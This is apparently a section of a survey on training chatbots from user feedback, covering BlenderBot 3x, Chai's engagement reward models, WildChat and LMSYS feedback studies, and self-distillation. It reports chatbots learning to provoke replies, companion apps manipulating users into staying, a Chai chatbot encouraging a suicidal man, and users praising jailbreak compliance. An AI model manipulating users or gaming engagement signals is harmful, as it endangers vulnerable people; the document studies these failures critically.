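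Within days, Fortune (2022) reported on the chatbot's offensive replies. Meta's head of fundamental AI research, Joelle Pineau, called them painful but defended the public test. According to Meta (2022), users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, though only a quarter of participants had given any feedback.

Users' behaviour was a bigger problem for training. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much hostile users, or "trolls", could damage a model trained on their labels. The model's error rate was 4% with honest labels and 31% when half the people supplying data were trolls.

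Shuster and colleagues report that the best defence brought it back down to 12%. This defence compares each person's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data, then removes suspicious examples, taking into account how often that person disagrees with the model. This works better than checking each label alone because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. But it can't work on ratings detached from user IDs, as Anthropic's are.

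Meta used the public conversations to train BlenderBot 3x. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of them in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They classed about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Crowdworkers judged 46% of users' messages and 77% of the chatbot's to be good in the adversarial conversations, compared with 75% and 86% in the others.

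The votes were informative but noisy. Crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked, not far above the 82.5% for messages without a vote. They also approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked. A reward model trained on some 94,000 user votes matched crowdworkers' judgements 80.7% of the time, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the cleaned votes raised this only slightly, to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker labels, since crowdworkers also supplied the test answers.

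The researchers tried several ways of using this data to train a smaller version with 3 billion parameters. They measured the share of its replies that their main reward model classed as good, which was 83.3% before the new training. Imitating users' messages lowered it to 79.0%. Training directly on users' votes raised it only to 85.1%, partly because so few messages had votes. When a reward model trained on those votes labelled all the other messages as well, the share reached 89.5%. Labelling with the main reward model, which had also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets, raised it to 90.4%, but in that case the same model both labelled the training data and judged the replies.

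For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used the main reward model, discarded positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages, and trained the chatbot in three rounds. They trained it to imitate good replies and applied a method called Cringe loss to bad ones. Cringe loss makes each token in a bad reply less likely relative to a likely alternative from the model's own predictions.

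In a sample of 213 harmless conversations, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. In a live test of 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. With so few conversations, the difference in thumbs-downs could easily be chance.

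BlenderBot 3x is good evidence that conversations with the public can improve a chatbot, but paid workers did much of the judging. The mistakes were also easy to spot without expertise, since the most common complaints were about replies that made no sense or went off topic.

### Learning from the user's next message

Meta released the BlenderBot conversations, and Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages to test whether they could do without votes (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023). They labelled each message as good or bad according to what the user did next. Under one rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Other rules required a reply of at least 5 or 20 words, or one that an automatic classifier labelled positive or joyful.

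For each rule, they trained a model to predict the label. The chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared that reply with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies per version for bad behaviour. In the table, "lead" is the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost.

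| What counted as a good sign | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

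Rewarding the chatbot whenever a user replied produced the worst behaviour and didn't improve quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot learned to pick messages that provoked people into answering. Rewarding long replies improved quality the most but also led to more unfriendly messages, perhaps because an angry user can write at length. Rewarding joyful replies improved quality nearly as much and halved the share of controversial messages from the chatbot.

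The differences in unfriendliness are small, with 25 unfriendly replies in 200 for the worst versions and 18 for the original. The difference in controversial replies is more convincing, with 49 under the "user replied" rule and 17 under the joy rule. However, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also steer people away from serious subjects, a drawback noted in the paper.

### Chai's tests on live users

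Pang and colleagues relied on crowdworkers to judge the result, but Chai could measure what its own users did. Irvine and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter chatbot that they had further trained on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. After that, they left its parameters unchanged. The chatbot generated four candidate replies each time, and they used a small reward model trained on users' behaviour to choose which one to send.

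More behavioural data made the reward model much more effective at prolonging conversations. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, and with 24 million examples the gain was about 50%. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 70%. The paper is rough, with an X in place of some results, but its main experiment is informative.

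In that experiment, Chai randomly assigned new users, in groups of at least 10,000, to different versions for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
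| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 users had still been active without the reward model, a 30% increase would raise that to 13. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points.

Chai showed that labels taken from behaviour, with no paid annotation, can change what a large number of people do. The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations but increased retention twice as much. The paper's table therefore doesn't support its summary, which presents higher retention as a result of longer conversations.

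### What a long conversation shows

People may talk longer because they are enjoying themselves or because the chatbot keeps failing. The pasta conversation would have been shorter if the first recipe had been right.

Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the replies. When Chai added a two-second delay to its chatbot, conversations became 6% shorter. Total length is a poor label for any one reply because the two are only weakly connected. When Pang and colleagues used models to predict from a single message how much longer a conversation would continue, the models were right less than 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

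A chatbot can also prolong a conversation against the user's wishes. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play the user on several companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye. They collected 1,200 responses and identified six manipulative tactics, including implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. If such a response keeps a user talking, a label based on conversation length counts it as a success. The study doesn't show that any company trained its chatbot to do this.

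The most serious case involved Chai itself. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) recounts how a Belgian man talked more and more with one of Chai's chatbots about his fears for the climate. The chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide six weeks after the conversations began. His widow blamed the chatbot. We can't tell from one case how often such harm occurs or what caused his death, but his growing use of the app clearly didn't mean it was helping him. A Chai co-founder told Motherboard, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the company itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

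OpenAI later rejected time spent as a measure of success in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. When users want a recipe or a piece of code, returning is better evidence of success than a long conversation, since people tend to abandon a tool that keeps failing them. It is weaker evidence for a companion chatbot, because users who have become dependent on it will also keep coming back.

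## User corrections in public chat logs: two studies with different results

Meta and Chai could study their own users, but researchers without a popular chatbot rely on chat logs that anyone can download. Two of the largest, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain about a million conversations each. Neither includes votes, so researchers have to look for feedback in what users wrote. Two groups trained models on feedback they found this way. One reported clear gains, while the other found that the feedback often did not help and sometimes made a model worse.

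### Who wrote the conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people at about 205,000 internet addresses used the service, and about three-quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Reddit users shared the link. It required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous. Automatic filters flagged 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing and 7% with a request for code.

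*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is skewed differently. Its conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a website where people could try 25 models, alone or side by side. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. Most users were hobbyists and researchers testing the models, so many probably didn't need the answers. Some messages follow a fixed template and may have come from scripts.

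Zheng and colleagues left users' votes out of the release but used them in a training experiment. They trained one copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the first copy scored 5.86 and the second copy 6.03. The second copy had more text to learn from, but the result suggests that who wrote an answer matters more than whether users liked it.

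### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M themselves. Of 223 usable conversations with more than one user message, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases, pointed out an error in 31 (explaining the fix in 18 of them), asked for something missing in 24, and praised the answer in 9.

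Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback. Satisfied users tend to leave, so conversations that last this long are mostly ones where the user keeps asking for changes.

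Larger counts rely on a language model to do the labelling. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's longer conversations:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

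Leaving out first requests, 36% of messages were further attempts with feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a different model on 10,000 follow-up messages from the same log and found that only 17% were negative and 1% positive. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Jin and colleagues also count messages that add detail to a request, whereas Peng and colleagues required an explicit judgement of the answer. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that the guests are vegan, only the first definition clearly covers the second message.

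Praise is rare in both counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting the chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit.

### Training on praised answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted far more feedback than they could label by hand, so they gave the conversations to Mixtral, an open language model, with descriptions of their five types of feedback. They instructed it to quote each piece of feedback from the user and name its type. A script then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages.

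The categories were essential. When the researchers asked only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages from the test conversations, none of which matched the human labels. With the categories, it returned 134, of which 58 were correct. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases, and more than half of the passages it returned were wrong, but it never confused praise with criticism.

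Only about a third of the million conversations had a second user message. From these, Mixtral extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative ones for every piece of praise.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters to copy only the answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained version of each model to the untrained one in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons, respectively.

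These gains alone are weak evidence that the praise mattered, because the models had previously learned only to continue text, and almost any collection of chatbot conversations would have taught them to answer questions. To check this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the largest model, Mistral-7B, on an equal number of random conversations. They also added a second stage that used KTO, the method for single yes-or-no labels, to make praised answers more likely and answers that users had called wrong less likely. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred each version to the untrained model.

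| Training data for Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | Eurus reward model | FsfairX reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Praised answers | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Praised answers, then KTO | 79% | 74% | 75% |

Choosing praised answers instead of random ones added three to six points, and KTO added another one to four. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, which is encouraging. But the researchers compared each version only with the untrained model, and no human judged the random-conversation version. The praised answers may also have come more often from the better chatbots in the log, in which case part of the gain would come from copying a stronger model.

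### How accurate the labels are

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for finding feedback and ran it on GPT-4o-mini. On the easier of two test sets, where nearly every message had been identified from a short excerpt as containing feedback or not, the model was right 81% of the time with the new prompt and 41% with an earlier one. On full conversations with every message labelled, its accuracy was 42% with the new prompt and 31% with the earlier one. In those conversations, the model found only 36% of the feedback with the new prompt, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

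The results look worse in a second test, which used the full conversations and separated praise from criticism. Only 30% of the messages labelled as negative were negative, and only 26% of those labelled as praise were praise. The two tests are inconsistent, because the first implies that about two-thirds of the messages contained feedback and the second implies that only about a quarter did. The labels were poor by either test, and Liu and colleagues used this method to choose their training data. The experiments below therefore test feedback as GPT-4o-mini detected it, which included many ordinary follow-up questions.

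### Praise for answers the model shouldn't have given

Even correctly labelled praise can be a bad training signal. From each log, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that had led to praise and found them slightly more toxic than random requests. They also saw that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. A model trained on this praise would learn to comply with such requests.

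In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were also of low quality. They averaged 0.18 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1 that covers features such as specificity and problem-solving, while random requests averaged 0.31. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored 0.33, slightly above the random ones.

Users can also make the opposite error and complain about a correct refusal. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. But when Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled answers from WildChat, correcting the 572 labels in which a user had objected to a justified refusal had a large effect. The model then preferred the refusal on 90.4% of test questions where refusing was right, up from 28.5%, but it preferred the helpful answer on only 72% of harmless questions, down from 97%.

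### Whether a complaint helps a stronger model

Liu and colleagues excluded the praise and asked whether complaints could show where a model needed to improve. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the logged models, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. One version of the prompt contained only the original request, and the other added the old answer and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the results.

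When the reward model's input included the complaint, the model scored the new answers above the old ones at least 81% of the time in both logs, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had been given the complaint. But in direct comparisons, answers written with the complaint beat answers written without it only 48% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% in WildChat. When the reward model's input left out the complaint, those two win rates fell to 19% and 9%.

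Some of that drop is unavoidable. If the judge is given only a request for a pasta recipe, a vegan recipe has no advantage over one with cream and bacon. But the complaint did not clearly improve GPT-4o-mini's answers even when the judge was given the complaint too. One explanation is that a stronger model often avoids the original mistake without help. Having to revise a weak draft may also have made its answers worse.

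### The training results

For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues chose 20,000 conversations for each version, had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer in each, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to copy those answers. The models were Vicuna-7B, which could already chat, and Mistral-7B, which started with very low scores. For comparison, they also applied KTO to the original answers, using only whether the user's reaction was positive or negative.

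They tested the models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, which consists of harder requests from the same source as WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | | | | |
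| KTO on original answers | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Requests with complaints, new answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Same, written with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO on original answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
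| Same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training Vicuna with KTO on LMSYS-Chat-1M left its MT-Bench score at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.33. KTO helped Mistral, especially with WildChat data, but far less than training it to copy GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests.

Choosing requests that had led to complaints, rather than random ones, made little difference. On MT-Bench, it raised Vicuna's score and lowered Mistral's with both logs. On WildBench, random requests gave higher scores in all four comparisons, but only one gap, Mistral's 56.2 against 51.7, was too large to attribute to chance. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, the gaps were 0.25 points or less. This is weak evidence that random requests are better, but it gives developers no good reason to search for complaints.

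Using the complaint's content had a larger effect. It produced the best MT-Bench score in three of the four cases, but on WildBench it did worse than the other two ways of using new answers in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because WildBench questions, which are about five times as long as MT-Bench questions, tend to state fully what the user wants.

The training method makes this plausible. The model sees only the original request, but its answer must satisfy a complaint the user made later. If a user asked for pasta and then complained about meat, the model learns to offer vegan food to people who never mentioned it. Guessing unstated wishes may help with a short, vague question, but it does harm when the user has already listed the requirements. It is especially risky because only about half of such corrections seem to apply to other users.

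### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions. Both groups found that Mistral-7B improves greatly when trained to copy almost any reasonable chatbot answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured gains against the model before any such training, which made the gains look large, but training on random conversations produced most of the same improvement. Liu and colleagues also used Vicuna, which had less room to improve, and harder questions, on which guessing what the user wanted could make answers worse.

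The two studies also used different training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained mainly on answers that users had praised, so users had some influence on what the model learned. In most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and users influenced only the choice of requests or the instructions for rewriting. The quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers could easily hide any benefit from the feedback.

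Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence that selecting responses by user praise works somewhat better than selecting them at random when teaching a model to chat. In Liu and colleagues' study, complaints added little when a stronger model was available to write the answers. Neither setting matches that of a leading laboratory, whose models can already chat and which may have no stronger model to copy. Liu and colleagues chose their set-up partly because they had no logs from newer models.

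### Whether the judges missed the improvement

In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded that the feedback had been useful and that automatic judges had failed to detect this. They planted errors in 2,000 answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked two newer models to revise them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when told what to fix. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, but less.

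They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which answer was better. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. It tended to miss the same errors as the revising model, and it often rewarded changes of style instead.

On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the model that judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with a human. On the planted errors, agreement was strong. Reading a complaint also makes it easier for a model to satisfy, even if the complaint is mistaken.

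The planted errors show convincingly that automatic judges can undervalue a real correction. This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because their rewritten answers did no better even when the judge could read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revision. They expect the result to carry over to training but didn't test that.

### New methods on old conversations

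Peng and colleagues did train a model, and their result is more favourable to feedback. They used their reward model to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had extensive chat training. They had Llama write eight answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama on each pair with DPO. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model picked the answers.

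Generating new answers during training seems to have been important. When Peng and colleagues made the pairs before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. The lack of new answers may also help explain the poor results with KTO, which trained Vicuna on old answers, many from other models. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

Jin and colleagues also used WildChat, to have a model rewrite its own answers. But neither study shows what users complain about when they talk to today's models. WildChat's first million conversations end in May 2024 and mostly feature GPT-3.5, whose mistakes were much easier to spot. A larger release continues until July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge late spikes in its daily numbers of conversations and IP addresses. Much of the traffic in those spikes didn't look like real conversation,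 and the paper used only the data from before September 2024.

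## Training on what the user says next: rewriting and self-distillation

A user who complains often explains what a better answer would contain. A thumbs-down on the first pasta recipe would only mark it as bad, but in the reply the user also asks for four portions and a vegan dish. Researchers can train on that content in two main ways without a stronger model to write the answers. In one, the model rewrites its answer using the reply and learns to prefer the rewrite. In the other, called self-distillation, the model keeps the original answer and calculates which of its words become less likely given the reply.

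### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, write new answers to replace ChatGPT's. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so some may not fit Llama's.

When a user tried again with feedback, the researchers gave Llama its earlier answer and the user's message and asked it to revise the answer. They then used the two versions as a training pair, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Llama also summarised each user's message history in up to five points about how that person likes to be answered, which the paper calls a persona.

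The researchers then trained Llama on the pairs with DPO, adding the persona to the prompt. If one user keeps asking for statistics, the model can learn to give statistics to people with that persona rather than to everyone.

Many of the pairs were poor, so the researchers filtered them. They discarded a rewrite if Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored it below the original. They also removed pairs whose rejected answer was short or had a very low score, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, since these often come from unclear requests. The reward model therefore strongly influenced which user complaints were used in training. Training on the unfiltered pairs added 2.5 points on tests based on real users and 3.3 on standard benchmarks, while training on the filtered pairs added 23.4 and 17.7.

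A second variant does not require a complaint from the user. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, Athene-RM-8B scores them with the persona in its input, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a DPO pair. The user supplies the request and the history the persona is based on, but the reward model ranks the answers.

In the table, "user test" is the share of comparisons that each version won against ChatGPT's original answers. OpenAI's o3 judged the comparisons and tried to choose as the user would. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard benchmarks of single requests with no user history. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for answer length.

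| Training | User test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

For the "from scratch" version, Llama answered the request again without seeing its first answer or the user's reply. This produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on the user test and nearly all of the gain on the two benchmarks, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the user's reply. The reply helped most where the judge knew something about the user.

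The paper's most striking result, 77.9% on AlpacaEval, depends even less on users' feedback. The same reward model reached 77.0% without any personas.

Ten people also compared answers and preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but this comparison can't separate the effect of users' replies from that of the rest of the training.

### Simulated complaints about mathematics

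Jin and colleagues also report that rewriting raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. No real users took part. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, generated complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and had Llama revise the solutions.

The result is encouraging because the simulated users never gave the right answer and the gains extended to science questions. But these users always knew where the first mistake was, because human annotators had already found it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a hard problem often doesn't know where the mistake is. The paper also compares the trained model only with the original Llama, so some of the gain might have come from attempting the problems again.

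That possibility matters because retrying helps by itself. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared feedback with unguided retries when models had ten attempts at a task. A model's own feedback changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points, depending on the type of task. Feedback from the best available teacher model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Informative feedback was clearly better than unguided retries, but not all feedback was.

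### Comparing the model with and without the reply

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid the rewrite by using self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher has extra information, in this case the user's next message.

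Let $x$ be the conversation before the answer, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The model goes through the answer twice, the second time with $o$ added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. At each position $i$, it assigns probabilities to every possible next token, given the tokens already written, $y_{<i}$. Write $\pi(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ without the user's message and $q(v)$ for its probability with it. The training goal is to move $\pi$ towards $q$ by reducing

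$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The teacher's probabilities $q$ stay fixed during each update. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v\nabla\pi(v).$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Since $\nabla\pi(v)=\pi(v)\nabla\log\pi(v)$, the direction that reduces the divergence is

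$$-\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\right].$$

This is the policy gradient again, with the logarithm in place of the reward minus the baseline. For the token that the model actually wrote, the logarithm is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

The paper calls $A_i$ the token-level advantage. It is positive for tokens that the user's message makes more likely. Training reinforces those tokens and suppresses the ones that the message makes less likely. The method needs no reward model and no new answer.

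In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
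| water | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped instead of writing it. After the comma, "water" is about as likely as before. If a developer had turned the complaint into a single negative reward for the whole answer, training would have made every token less likely, including the correct "YES".

The method also doesn't need a separate step to identify which messages are feedback, a task GPT-4o-mini did badly on the same kind of log. When a user received a draft email and then asked an unrelated question, 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero, so training on that message would have changed the model little.

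However, the model has to treat the user's message as advice. A model that treated it purely as evidence could learn the wrong lesson. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,P(o\mid x,y),$$

so the message raises the probability of answers that would have provoked it. People are more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that breaks the rule, and this calculation would therefore favour the bad answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Bayes' rule in a theoretical argument that their method maximises the user's hidden reward, though they call the assumptions idealised. In practice, the correction points the right way only if the model follows the instruction to use the message as guidance.

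### Results for four models

For training, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no second user message. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy for all four models.

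The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The hard prompts (mostly mathematics and coding) and the creative writing tasks come from a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
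| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Scores changed little for the two Olmo models, which come from different training stages of the same model. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 0.2 points amounts to one more prompt passed.

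The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the follow-up message. That could explain the drop for Qwen3-4B, but four models are too few to test this. The larger gains were mostly on benchmarks where a judge compares answers, while knowledge scores barely changed, so the training seems to have affected how the models answered more than what they knew.

### Did the gains come from the user's words?

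Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that logs like WildChat make it hard to tell whether a model has learned from user feedback or from another company's model. In this case, copying the GPT answers in the log is unlikely to explain the results. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2.

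Another test replaced the selected conversations with the same number of random ones from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly below its level before training. Conversations rich in feedback evidently helped more, but they may also have contained better requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the users' replies.

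A cleaner test would be to train the model on the same conversations after swapping each reply for one from a different conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at how unrelated replies affected the advantages in a few examples, but don't report training a model on such replies.

Zheng and Dou (2026), in *Shuffled OPSD*, made a similar swap in mathematics. The teacher normally has a worked solution to the problem the student is attempting, but they gave it a solution to an unrelated problem. On three sizes of Qwen3, training with the matching solution raised average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 2.4 points over the untrained model, while training with the unrelated solution raised it by 3.1, 2.5 and 2.7 points.

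One reason may be that their teacher used a mode designed for long reasoning, while the student didn't. In a related test on the smallest model, switching that mode off for the teacher lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The only difference between Kleine Buening and colleagues' teacher and student was that the teacher saw the user's message, so the result may not carry over. Still, the result means that a gain from self-distillation is weak evidence that the extra text was informative.

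The raw next message may also give the teacher poor guidance. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applied the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. A teacher given only what happened next did 4.5 points worse than one also given the final outcome and a written diagnosis of the step. A teacher given only the diagnosis did just 1.0 point worse than the one given all three. In a chat, the equivalent would be to work out what the user's complaint implies before training on it.

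### Which parts of a reply to learn from

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method called SLIFT. Before training, the model splits each user reply into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. A "Fix" is something every fully correct answer to that request must satisfy. A "Spec" is a compatible preference that some correct answers satisfy and others don't. Anything that gives no reliable guidance, such as an unrelated request, is "Null".

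In the pasta conversation, the reminder that four people are coming is a Fix, because the user had already asked for four portions. The request for a vegan dish is a Spec, so it shouldn't change how the model answers everyone.

SLIFT handles Fixes and Specs with separate adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a fixed model. The first learns from Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second learns from Specs. In use, it takes the request and the first adapter's answer, infers whether a preference like those in the Specs applies, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change.

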